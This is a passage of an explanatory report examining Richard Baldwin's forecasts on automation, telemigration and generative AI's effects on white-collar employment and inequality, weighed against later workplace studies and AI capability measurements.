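# Richard Baldwin on generative AI and the speed of white-collar disruption

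## What had Baldwin forecast for office work before ChatGPT?

Richard Baldwin is a trade economist at IMD Business School in Lausanne and the founder of VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy. He is best known for two books. *The Great Convergence* (2016) explained how information technology had moved factory work to developing countries, and *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019) forecast that digital technology would soon have a comparable effect on office work in rich countries. The second book came out more than three years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images, speech or code on request) to the general public. Baldwin's views on generative AI have shifted since then, but they start from the 2019 forecast.

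"Globotics" is Baldwin's word for globalisation and robotics affecting service jobs at the same time, with "robotics" broadened to include office software. His forecast contained three claims, any of which could be wrong even if the others were right. He expected software to automate a good deal of routine office work. He also expected telemigration, in which people in one country work remotely for an office in another. Finally, he expected both changes to displace workers faster than rich economies could find them new jobs.

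Baldwin's forecast rests on his view of globalisation as arbitrage: firms buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive, once the price gap exceeds the cost of trading. In Trade for Development News' *Globalisation, Robotics and Pathways to Development*, he divided the history of globalisation into periods according to which cost had fallen. Cheaper shipping let goods cross borders. From the early 1990s, cheaper communication let firms send stages of production, and the know-how to run them, to low-wage countries. Digital technology is now cutting the cost of moving people, so office work is crossing borders while the workers stay at home.

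### Automation of office tasks

In an interview about the book, Baldwin told Knowledge at Wharton that until about 2016, a programmer had to know every logical step in advance and write it down. With machine learning, the computer instead estimates an enormous statistical model from examples (a million pictures of cats, ten million of other things) and uses it to guess. This gave computers abilities such as reading and understanding speech. Baldwin called these "gateway skills" in *Globots and telemigrants*, an interview with Nelson, because firms had kept people in many office jobs so that somebody could open the email or answer the phone and work out what the customer wanted.

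Baldwin's example was his own phone company, Swisscom. A customer writes to ask for ten days of coverage in the United States. An employee reads the message, then changes the subscription in one database and the bill in another. Baldwin thought robotic process automation, software that works through a firm's existing programs much as a clerk would, could already handle the whole sequence a hundred times faster than the employee and with fewer errors. He expected jobs made up of such sequences to go first, naming accounting, IT and the online handling of data.

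Baldwin did not expect whole occupations to disappear. The tractor, he said, changed what farmers did and reduced the number of farmers, yet farming survived as an occupation. The tractor is an example of augmentation, in which technology makes a worker faster or better at a task the worker still does, and it shows that augmentation can also reduce employment. That happens only if demand for the work grows more slowly than output per worker. Baldwin tended not to mention this condition. "We will need fewer people to do the same amount of work," he told The World (2019), and the forecast of job losses depends heavily on the amount of work staying the same.

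In getAbstract's *Almost everyone's job will be changed by this*, an interview from October 2019, Baldwin suggested that the effect of automation might first appear inside a firm as a stop in hiring. An immigration officer in New Zealand had just told him that staff liked the automated passport booths. Management had dismissed nobody because visitor numbers were rising, but it had stopped training new officers. Baldwin was also hopeful that average workers would gain expert abilities. He guessed that in "say 10 years" AI would let nurses make diagnoses and paralegals offer legal advice.

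Baldwin thought the most human tasks were safe from automation: motivating and managing people, creativity, applying ethics and coping with unknown situations. His forecast about creativity has held up least well. For the list, he relied on a review of workplace capacities by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm. He reasoned that machine learning needs a large data set, a clear question and a clear outcome, so people would keep the work where those are missing. Drawing architectural plans and searching legal documents met those requirements, so he did not consider them safe, and he concluded that more education would not by itself protect anyone.

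### Telemigration

An economics professor in Zurich earns about twenty times as much as one in Manila. Baldwin (2019), in *Digital technology and telemigration*, an excerpt from the World Trade Organization's annual report, used that gap to show why firms would want foreign office workers. What had stopped them was that many services require the provider and the buyer to be in the same place at the same time. He saw four developments wearing the obstacle down:

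- Firms had reorganised themselves so that their own staff could telecommute, and could now fit in a foreigner for at least some tasks.
- Online freelancing platforms, of which Upwork was the largest, let firms find, hire, pay, manage and fire people abroad. Baldwin expected them to be the "container ships" of telemigration.
- Machine translation had improved radically once the United Nations and several parliaments posted millions of human-translated sentences online, which technology companies used to train their models.
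- Video rooms and screens mounted on wheeled robots made distant colleagues seem present.

Baldwin expected translation mainly to increase the number of people competing for office work. In *The globotics upheaval*, Baldwin (2019) predicted that telemigrants would soon include "almost every educated person in the world". They would not have to be as good as the people they replaced. He told Knowledge at Wharton that employers would gain most from people who could do "more or less" the same job for a tenth of the price.

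Service workers were poorly prepared for this competition because most had never faced any. Baldwin told Nelson that a car plant survives in Britain only if it can compete with plants elsewhere, but much of London's service work had never faced that test. He expected the share of uncompetitive workers to be far higher in services than in manufacturing. Telecommuters were the most exposed, and he compared them to the hero of a Greek tragedy because, by arranging to work from home, they had shown their employers that the work could be done from anywhere. The book cited an estimate from research by the economists Alan Krueger and Alan Blinder that roughly half the work in management, business and finance could be done from abroad. Tasks sheltered from telemigration were easier to define than tasks sheltered from software, since they included anything that requires a person in the room or at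 the machine.

### Speed and backlash

Baldwin expected unusual speed mainly because of how digital technology grows. *Globotics and development* (Baldwin and Forslid, 2019) described it as advancing in increments "that get twice as large every couple of years or so". In Graduate Institute's *Richard Baldwin* (2018), he said this growth repeatedly surprises people because exponential growth doesn't match the way they instinctively extrapolate. His second reason was incentives. He told Nelson that AI companies hope to get rich by displacing workers, while creating jobs is much slower, so displacement would outrun creation "at least in the next few years".

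This argument has a gap, because faster computers displace workers only once firms change how they work, and firms change at their own pace. An awkward example from Baldwin's later research is remote work, which most employers had used little before the Covid-19 pandemic, even though the technology had existed for years.

Baldwin's forecasts of job losses were large and very imprecise. WorkingNation's *Think about that. Then think about it again* quotes the book's forecast that "over the next few years" white-collar robots would displace a number of jobs "somewhere between big and enormous", where big meant one job in ten and enormous meant six in ten. With such a wide range and no clear deadline, the forecast is hard to prove wrong. He also echoed warnings that automation would displace 800 million jobs in the next decade or so. He was more careful in interviews. He told Knowledge at Wharton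 that he had nothing to add to the experts he had surveyed, who were guessing, and he told getAbstract that the speed of change was "impossible to know". That leaves his claim that jobs would disappear faster than new ones appeared.

Even so, he did not foresee mass unemployment. He expected most displaced office workers to move into worse service jobs (paralegals would become Uber drivers, he said). In the long run he thought work would become more interesting, but he saw danger in the transition. Wannaphong Durongkaveroj, who reviewed the book for LSE, describes its argument as a sequence of transformation, upheaval, backlash and resolution. In the backlash, professionals would join factory workers already hurt by robots and Chinese competition, and would demand some protection from the pace of change. Durongkaveroj thought the book did not adequately explain how discontent would turn into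 violent protest. Baldwin hedged here as well, saying that he was not predicting a huge upheaval, only that one was "not at all unlikely".

### The 2021 estimate

When the pandemic sent many office workers home, Baldwin asked how many of their jobs would go abroad. Baldwin and Dingel (2021), in *Telemigration and development*, started from the classification of 817 occupations in Blinder (2007), *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* Blinder first asked whether the worker must be close to a specific US work location. If not, he asked whether the worker must be close to a work unit, such as the rest of a factory's staff, and if so, whether that unit had to be in the United States.

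| Blinder's category | What the job requires | Examples | US workers, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Highly offshorable | Neither a specific US location nor closeness to a work unit | Programmers, data entry keyers | 8.2 million |
| II. Offshorable | Closeness to a work unit that could move abroad | Most factory jobs, credit analysts | 20.7 million |
| III. Non-offshorable | Closeness to a work unit that must stay in the US | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 8.8 million |
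| IV. Highly non-offshorable | Presence at a specific US location | Child care workers, dentists | 92.6 million |

The first two categories make up 22% of the 130.3 million jobs, and adding the third brings the share to 29%. These are Blinder's figures for jobs that could move, and they don't measure how many would.

Baldwin and Dingel wanted to know which jobs would move abroad, not only which could. They argued first that a foreign worker is rarely a perfect substitute for a domestic one, even with the same education and job title. The jobs people can do remotely tend to be those that depend most on language and social skill. On a US government scale from 1 to 5, command of English rates 4.96 for public relations specialists. A specialist in Seattle can work from home, but one in Hanoi probably couldn't do quite the same job.

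They then estimated the likely volume of telemigration with a gravity equation, the standard tool for predicting trade between two countries from their economic size and the barriers between them. In their version the value V of services that one country sells to another is

V = τ^(1−σ) × Y × E ÷ (Ω × P^(1−σ))

Y is the income of the selling country's teleworkers, E is what the buying country spends on teleworkable labour, and τ is the cost of trade between them. Ω measures the seller's overall access to markets, P is a price index for all the suppliers competing in the buyer's market, and σ, which is greater than 1, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. Lower trade costs raise V. But if the other terms stay constant, a given percentage fall in costs raises trade by the same percentage whatever the size of the flow, so a small flow stays small.

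The flows were small. In the book-chapter version, Baldwin and Dingel imagined cutting the distance between two countries by a quarter, which would be like moving Bangalore close to Taipei to bring it nearer Palo Alto. Their estimates implied about 18% more trade. (Applying their elasticity exactly gives closer to 23%, which would not change the conclusion.) The United States bought $11.1 billion of "other business services" from India in 2019. At $2.34 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, that would pay for 2.38 million telemigrants. An 18% increase would add 420,000, while India's labour force is about half a billion. The effect of distance on trade was also weakening slowly. At the rate they measured for 2005 to 2019, trade would take decades to change appreciably. They concluded that telemigration "should not be much of a threat" to service workers in rich countries unless something radical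 changed.

Baldwin and Dingel acknowledged that the calculation is crude, and it probably starts too low because the trade category they used leaves out software services. They also doubted the model, since standard trade models assume a pattern of productivity that rules out tipping points, and they sketched an alternative without that assumption. In it, rich countries have a large productivity lead in a few sophisticated services, such as finance and engineering, and a smaller, nearly uniform lead in everything else. Plotted task by task, the pattern looks like a hockey stick. While trade costs are high, poor countries export almost no services, because their low wages cannot make up for both lower productivity and the cost of trading. Once trade costs fall far enough, many tasks with similar productivity gaps become worth buying abroad at nearly the same time. This formalizes the 2019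 forecast, but Baldwin and Dingel offered no evidence that productivity in services has this shape, and said that establishing it would take substantial empirical work.

The paper appeared in October 2021. The next month Baldwin said in public, "If you can do your job from home, be scared. Be very scared." He explained that somebody in India or elsewhere would do the work for much less. The warning is hard to reconcile with the central estimate he had just published, though it fits the hockey stick reasonably well. Thier (2022), in *Remote work could be the reason you don’t have a job*, quoted it without its date in *Fortune* two months before ChatGPT's release. Thier (2023), in *Remote work could be why you lose your job*, did the same in April 2023, when a reader might easily have taken it for a comment on AI. Both articles credit Blinder's four categories to Baldwin and Dingel. The paper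 concluded that "some" of the tasks people can do remotely would inevitably go to telemigrants, and both articles overstate this by leaving out the "some".

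## Did Baldwin think generative AI would replace office workers, and how soon?

*Growth Summit 2023* (2023), a World Economic Forum press release from a meeting in Geneva that May, quotes Baldwin as saying that AI won't take your job, "it's someone using AI who will take your job". People still quote the remark. He sounded much calmer than in 2019, when, according to Knowledge at Wharton, he argued that globotics could displace workers faster than ever before. Early in 2023 the podcast Trade Splaining had invited him back to discuss what ChatGPT meant for his past predictions about work and trade.

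The remark is about who gets the job and leaves open how many jobs there will be. If one bookkeeper using ChatGPT can take over a colleague's work, somebody using AI has taken that colleague's job, and the firm employs one fewer bookkeeper. In Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024), Baldwin said he wasn't sure he had coined the phrase. He compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill, which makes the job easier without replacing the person using it. The article also gave two cases that suggest otherwise. IBM's marketing chief said the company's human resources staff had gone from 800 to 60 because it could automate repetitive tasks, and the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Both figures came from the companies, and IBM sells AI, so the figures may overstate what the technology can do.

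In a June 2024 talk, Baldwin suggested that AI may be like Microsoft Office: every company will adopt it, services will improve, and few people will lose their jobs, according to Markus' Academy's summary, *The 3rd Big Shift in Globalization* (2025). He continued to use this comparison. In a column for IMD the month after the talk, he expected some "reshuffling of employment" but jobs for everyone.

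### The argument of December 2024

Baldwin explained his reasons that December in a talk in Tokyo at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a think tank with ties to the Japanese government. RIETI's staff wrote the published account, *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization* (2024), so its wording may not always be his. In his own slides for the talk, *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation* (Baldwin, 2024), he limited the subject to generative AI, so he was not taking back what he had said about other office software.

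Baldwin started from the premise that generative AI does not work on its own, because somebody has to ask for a draft, check it and correct it. RIETI reports his observation that consultants using ChatGPT got help with first drafts but spent more time editing, because they had to verify work they had not produced. He concluded that the technology augments workers and does not automate their work. The experiments he cited do not fully support that conclusion, because they measured how much people's work improved when they were given ChatGPT, which cannot show whether software could do the job without them.

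Baldwin also thought firms would treat generative AI as a service input, like Microsoft Office, rather than as capital equipment, like a factory robot. A manufacturer buys a robot in the hope of producing more cheaply than its rivals. Baldwin expected all firms to use generative AI, so each would need it to stay competitive but none would gain an edge. He may be right about competition between firms, but that does little to protect jobs. If every firm can do the same work with fewer people, they may all reduce their staff, just as office software reduced the need for typists.

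The most original part of Baldwin's argument contrasts making toasters with writing reports about marketing them. A factory makes identical toasters, so when productivity rises it can make the same number with fewer workers. Reports vary from client to client, and Baldwin thought office workers rarely finish everything they would like to, leaving "a long tail of unfilled tasks & messy compromises to meet the deadline".

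On a slide he labelled a conjecture, Baldwin proposed that the long tail of tasks workers normally have no time for would absorb the productivity gains from generative AI across much of the service sector. Quality would rise, and few jobs would be lost. Suppose an analyst has a week to write a report and normally has no time to check competitors' prices. With ChatGPT, she finishes the draft two days early and spends those days on the prices. Her employer gets a better report in the same week for the same wages.

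To make this plausible, he asked his audience how much time the laptop and the smartphone had saved them. He thought people still worked as long as before, on much the same tasks, and RIETI summarises his view of both devices as "transformative, but not disruptive". The analogy shows only that people who have jobs don't go home earlier. Offices might still employ fewer people than they would have without the devices. The conjecture also depends on somebody paying for the extra quality. A client who was happy with the old report may prefer to pay less for it, and the analyst's employer may then decide it needs fewer analysts.

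Imazato Kazuyuki, a director at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry who commented on the talk, questioned whether generative AI would remain in a supporting role. Because the technology was developing ever faster, he asked whether it could automate whole service processes. He did not think this would be bad news for Japan, whose population is shrinking. Baldwin replied that generative AI does not affect a huge number of low-skilled workers, because they do not produce content, and that its effects would be flatter than those of factory automation. His example was e-discovery, software that law firms began using around 20 years ago to process and analyse legal documents. The firms hired fewer young lawyers to read the documents and more people without law degrees who could assess the output.

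This doesn't answer Imazato's question about what the technology would become. The example also weakens Baldwin's argument, because e-discovery did take over the reading, and the young lawyers whom the firms no longer hired lost out even though other people gained. When an audience member mentioned AI actors, Baldwin conceded that generative AI can replace people in a limited number of situations, but said a team would still check and edit an AI voiceover.

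Asked about education, Baldwin said that what people do in offices would not change much over the next five years, but how they do it would, for example because firms would send some services abroad. Counted from the talk, the five years end in December 2029. In 2019, he had written that he expected office software in general to displace at least one job in ten within a few years.

### The 2026 provocations

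By 2026 Baldwin sounded less relaxed. IMA India, a research firm and forum for executives, reported that he offered provocations in a talk it hosted and did not mean them as predictions. This account is second-hand, and his slides for a forum in Bangkok in May, *Trade Policy in a Fragmented World* (Baldwin, 2026), don't help to check it because they discuss AI only in connection with offshoring.

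He still did not expect AI to reduce total employment permanently. Some sectors might be severely disrupted, but workers would move to other sectors and kinds of work, as they always had. AI would mainly destroy job descriptions. He also addressed demand, which he had tended to leave out in 2019. When output per worker rises, prices may fall or quality may improve, and customers may then want more. In the nineteenth century, mechanisation made goods so much cheaper that manufacturing took on more workers. From the late twentieth century, information technology pushed workers out of manufacturing and into services, but total employment held up.

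Productivity and demand together determine employment. In an invented example, 100 accountants each prepare 10 reports a year, and AI raises that to 15 each. The number of accountants needed is then the number of reports clients want divided by 15.

| Reports clients want each year | Accountants needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (no change) | 67 |
| 1,300 | 87 |
| 1,500 | 100 |
| 1,800 | 120 |

Output per accountant has grown by half, so demand must also grow by half to keep everyone employed. If wages are the only cost and stay the same, and firms pass the whole saving on to clients, employment changes by a factor of

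a^(ε−1)

Here a is the factor by which output per worker rises (1.5 in the example), and ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1%. Employment rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Under the long-tail conjecture, the accountants would spend the time saved improving their reports, so each would still finish 10 and all 100 would keep their jobs.

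The outcome for any one occupation can therefore be good or bad. For the whole economy, Baldwin relied on the historical record, which is a reasonable guide to whether displaced workers eventually find other work. It is less reassuring about how long they will take and how well the new jobs will pay, which were his main worries in 2019.

Baldwin warned of a "Holy Cow" moment, when people who were alarmed by a new technology and then relaxed because little happened discover that it has moved well beyond what their businesses had planned for. He drew on Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. He thought generative AI made such a moment more likely because AI systems were beginning to improve agents and workflows, so progress might not follow a straight line. He gave no date, though IMA India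 adds that the moment may come sooner than anyone realises.

In Tokyo he had seen "no huge transformation". Anyone reassured by that would now be in the complacent phase he was warning about. The two statements are compatible if the surprise comes after 2029, but there is no sign he meant this. He also seems to have softened his premise that generative AI needs a person. On offshoring, IMA India's account discusses where firms might put the worker "if a human still needs to remain in the loop", although the "if" may be the host's wording rather than his.

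### Evidence from workplaces and payrolls

Danish data give some support to the long-tail conjecture. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT arrived. Two years after its release, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. That is roughly what Baldwin expected, although these may not be the neglected tasks he had in mind. The records stop in December 2024, the month of the Tokyo talk, so they don't cover the more capable systems that followed.

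In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied US employment up to June 2026 using records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups using existing ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to language models, then followed employment in each group by age from ChatGPT's release onwards.

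Baldwin's claim about total employment holds up so far. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

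The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and much less because young people left or lost their jobs. Baldwin had described this kind of adjustment in 2019, in his example of New Zealand's immigration officers, and again in his example of e-discovery. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from the AI company Anthropic on whether people ask its Claude model to do a task for them or to help them with it. Young workers' employment fell mostly in occupations where people mainly ask Claude to do the task, and was flat or rising where they mainly ask for help. Baldwin's distinction between automation and augmentation is therefore useful, but generative AI seems to do both, whereas he had said in 2024 that it only augments.

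Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that they are describing a pattern and have not shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used US unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and that its rise relative to other occupations tracked interest rates. They also found from LinkedIn profiles that recent graduates were already having more trouble getting into exposed jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but the firms adopting chatbots were not driving it. But the American gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI is a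 more convincing explanation for this recent widening than for the problems that began before ChatGPT.

### AI agents and the five-year claim

Baldwin's premise that generative AI does not work on its own has held up worst. AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, can now complete long pieces of software work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that a model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. For software tasks, the best figure rose from about five hours to about 12 early in 2026, with a wide margin of error. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026),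 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. People still assign the work and often review it, but someone who hands over a week's work and reads the result is closer to a manager than to a person operating a tool.

Agents do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from the same update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Writing a report on marketing toasters is probably more like these tasks than like writing code that can be checked by running it. Baldwin's point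 about customised services may therefore be a better reason to expect people to remain in offices than his claim that the software needs a person.

Baldwin's five-year claim runs until the end of 2029. If the doubling continued at the same rate until then, the tasks would double in length about ten more times, and very little office work would be too long for an agent. Nobody knows whether it will continue, and even if it does, firms may take years to reorganise around agents. The claim will also be hard to judge because Baldwin allowed that offices might change how they work while still doing much the same things, as a law firm would if it handed its legal research to agents.

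## Which occupations did he name as exposed, and who did he expect to gain?

In his July 2024 IMD column *AI's new skills twist*, Baldwin argued that generative AI would make incomes in rich countries more equal. He also discussed several professions he expected AI to change.

Baldwin's argument depends on which workers a new technology helps most. From 1870 to 1970, he wrote, engines, drills and tractors made manual workers more productive and did much less for people who worked with their heads, so lower-paid workers earned more and inequality fell. Computers reversed this because people generally needed a degree to make good use of them. Computers therefore raised the pay of workers who already earned more, while robots and automated processes replaced manual workers. Baldwin calls this the first skills twist and traces it to the arrival of the computer on a chip in 1973.

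His "new skills twist" is the claim that generative AI helps less-skilled workers more than highly skilled ones. He reasoned that professionals at the top of their field earn a lot because long experience has taught them to recognise patterns. Machine learning finds patterns in data, so wherever data captures a professional's experience, a model can reproduce the skill at almost no cost, which makes the experience less scarce and therefore less valuable. According to RIETI, he said in Tokyo that "GenAI is trained on the best and given to the rest." How far this goes depends on how much of that experience is recorded. A patient's file contains the diagnosis, for example, but may not include what first made the doctor suspicious.

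The economist David Autor had made a similar but more cautious argument earlier that year in Noema's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. He described an opportunity that depended on people using AI well and limited it to workers with the "necessary foundational training". Baldwin instead made a forecast, and wrote that people who expected technology to keep widening inequality were "simply wrong".

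### Middle jobs and the copy editor

Baldwin's main example was a hospital nurse who uses medical AI to diagnose patients, plan their treatment and spot conflicts between treatments. The nurse could take over tasks that doctors used to do. A doctor with the same software would also gain, but less. Baldwin expected this to create "middle jobs", which rank between the professional and the assistant. He saw room for them between lawyers and paralegals, engineers and road chiefs (presumably the people who run road crews), and architects and drafting technicians.

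Baldwin was already saying in his 2019 interviews that AI would let nurses diagnose and paralegals advise. But at that time he also expected paralegals to end up driving for Uber, and by 2024 he expected them to move up. Whether they can will depend partly on licensing rules, which determine who may prescribe a drug or represent a client. Professions tend to defend these rules, and Baldwin did not discuss them in the column.

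Baldwin's optimism fits copy editors less well. Learning to check grammar, spelling and house style takes years, and he wrote that generative AI offers a shortcut. Somebody must still correct the software's mistakes, but one editor using AI might do the work of "an entire team" and have time left for other skilled tasks. He presented this as augmentation, which is accurate for the editor who stays. But if the team had five members, clients would have to want five times as much copy-editing to keep the other four in work. Cheaper editing would probably attract some new customers, since a lot of text now goes out unedited, but a fivefold increase seems unlikely.

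Baldwin thought manual workers in rich countries had little to fear, because most of the mechanical automation there had already happened. This argument is more convincing for generative AI than for robots, and he acknowledged in Tokyo that robots might replace people in some new areas. He suggested there might be more work for coaches and educators. As in 2019, he thought motivating and managing people were safe because AI lacked the data to learn them. That argument is weaker for teachers, who spend much of their time explaining what is already in textbooks.

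### Women's jobs

In his 2026 talk Baldwin added that AI would displace more women than men. According to IMA India, he drew on a study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency. The study found that generative AI is best at tasks such as copy-editing, translation and routine formatting, which are concentrated in occupations where women are overrepresented. In 2024 Baldwin had used copy-editing as an example of work that AI would augment, but in this talk it was an example of work that AI might take away.

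The ILO published the study in March 2026. Its researchers used data from 84 countries and an index of how exposed each occupation and its tasks are to generative AI, according to OHS Reps' *ILO REPORT*. Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report* (2026) reported that they found about 29% of female-dominated occupations were exposed, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. At the highest level of automation risk, the figures were 16% for women's jobs and 3% for men's. Women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries, according to Manila Bulletin's *ILO* (2026).

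These figures describe what AI could do in the jobs women hold now, not how many women will lose them. The ILO had estimated a year earlier that one job in four worldwide was exposed, but thought AI was more likely to transform jobs than to cause widespread losses, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025).

The 2025 study found that women and clerical workers faced the highest risk of radical change. Clerical workers have no obvious place in Baldwin's account of middle jobs, which pairs each profession with an assistant who already knows something about the work. A nurse can take over part of what a doctor does, but it is unclear which profession a data entry clerk would move towards. Women may therefore be overrepresented among both those who gain and those who lose, since they hold most nursing and paralegal jobs as well as most clerical ones.

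### The income arithmetic

In his Tokyo slides, Baldwin reduced the case for greater equality to two percentages. Generative AI raises the skills of high earners by 10% and those of low earners by 30%, and their incomes rise by the same percentages. Here is the calculation for a lawyer and a paralegal, with invented salaries:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $120,000 | $132,000 |
| Paralegal | $60,000 | $78,000 |
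| Gap | $60,000 | $54,000 |
| Lawyer's pay ÷ paralegal's pay | 2.00 | 1.69 |

The ratio of the higher salary to the lower one falls by about 15% whatever the starting salaries (1.1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.85). The gap in dollars narrows only if the higher salary is less than three times the lower one. A surgeon on $300,000 would gain $30,000 while the paralegal would gain $18,000, so the gap between them would widen.

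The calculation assumes that pay follows productivity. If the paralegal's employer and its clients kept two-thirds of the benefit, her pay would rise by 10%, the same as the lawyer's, and the ratio would stay at two.

It also assumes that few people lose their jobs, which Baldwin stated on a later slide as "little jobs displacement". Suppose a firm employs ten paralegals and has no extra work for them. Once each is 30% more productive, the firm needs the equivalent of only 7.7. At $78,000 each, they cost $600,000, the same as ten did before, so the raises for those who stay equal the wages lost by those who leave.

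Baldwin's slides describe the people who gain 30% as low-skilled and low-income. But he also says that few low-skilled workers produce content, so a cleaner would not get the 30%, at least not directly. The argument applies better to people in the middle, such as paralegals and nurses.

Baldwin accepted that the very few people who control the technology might become extremely rich. In his IMD column, he compared them to football stars and said their wealth matters little as long as most people are doing better. Those wider gains depend on AI companies keeping their prices low, which he expected even near-monopolies to do.

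### The early experiments

Baldwin's slides give no source for the 10% and 30%, but the figures resemble the results of an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that he cited in the same talk. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. They released a working paper in September 2023 and published the final version in March 2026. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises the final version.

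One set of tasks involved developing and marketing a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. (Baldwin had put the gain in quality at 40%.) Consultants who had scored in the bottom half of an initial test improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%.

The consultants also worked on a brand strategy case in which the answer depended on clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clues, and consultants tended to trust it. Baldwin told his Tokyo audience that AI had harmed performance on such problems, but he did not apply the result to middle jobs. If experienced consultants overlook GPT-4's errors, a nurse with less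 training in diagnosis may too.

Baldwin's other main source was Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Early in 2023 they gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second task, which cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. The correlation between people's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT and only 0.14 in the group with it. With ChatGPT, weaker writers got better grades, the best writers kept theirs, and both finished sooner.

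Most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and evaluators graded their work no higher than ChatGPT's raw output. The weak writers caught up largely because they and the strong writers were both submitting ChatGPT's work. This explanation is less encouraging for Baldwin than the result itself, because an employer who noticed would have little reason to pay the weak writers more.

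Noy and Zhang suggested that if working with AI takes only basic knowledge, many more people can do the job, and wages may fall even as productivity rises. They also asked whether advertising would need one senior manager directing ChatGPT or ten juniors editing its output. Middle jobs resemble the juniors' work, but the role of Baldwin's copy editor is closer to the senior manager's.

### Does the levelling hold up?

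Both experiments used short tasks and models that are now old. They also compared stronger and weaker members of a fairly uniform group, so they show mediocre consultants catching up with good ones, which is limited evidence that nurses could catch up with doctors.

A newer experiment comes closer to testing Baldwin's claim by comparing people with different levels of education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from their boss. Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree outperformed those with less education by 0.548 standard deviations. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. When participants then answered questions without the assistant, those who had used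 it did no worse than those who hadn't, but a sizeable gap between the education groups reappeared. The result supports Baldwin's view that AI can stand in for some education, though the task didn't require the kind of specialist knowledge that separates a paralegal from a lawyer.

Studies of real workplaces differ on who gains most from AI. As Cruces and colleagues recount, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found gains of 30% to 34% among novice or less-skilled agents, with little effect on the most experienced. But Daniotti and colleagues studied data on more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. When Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, it helped those who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. One plausible reason for the difference is that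 a support agent can copy a good answer, whereas an entrepreneur has to judge which advice to follow.

Who uses the tool also matters. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, the lowest-rated fifth of agents had a usage rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.3% for the highest-rated fifth, which would help narrow the gap between them. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject and found a new source of inequality in how skilled people were at getting good answers out of the model and checking them. This skill predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not, and people who lacked it gained little or even did worse. Baldwin, by contrast, had told his Tokyo audience that generative AI is easy to use without reading a manual.

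### From productivity to pay

Even if the levelling of performance holds, pay may not become more equal. Two recent labour-market models include the mechanism behind middle jobs, in which AI lowers the expertise an occupation requires and lets more people compete for the work, but they produce opposite results for wage inequality.

Althoff and Reichardt (2025), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, support Baldwin. In their model, average wages rise by 24%, wages in the bottom half rise by more than 40%, and wages at the top barely change. Baldwin expected modest gains for professionals, but in the model wages fall for two of the professions he named, architects and engineers, as less-skilled workers move in.

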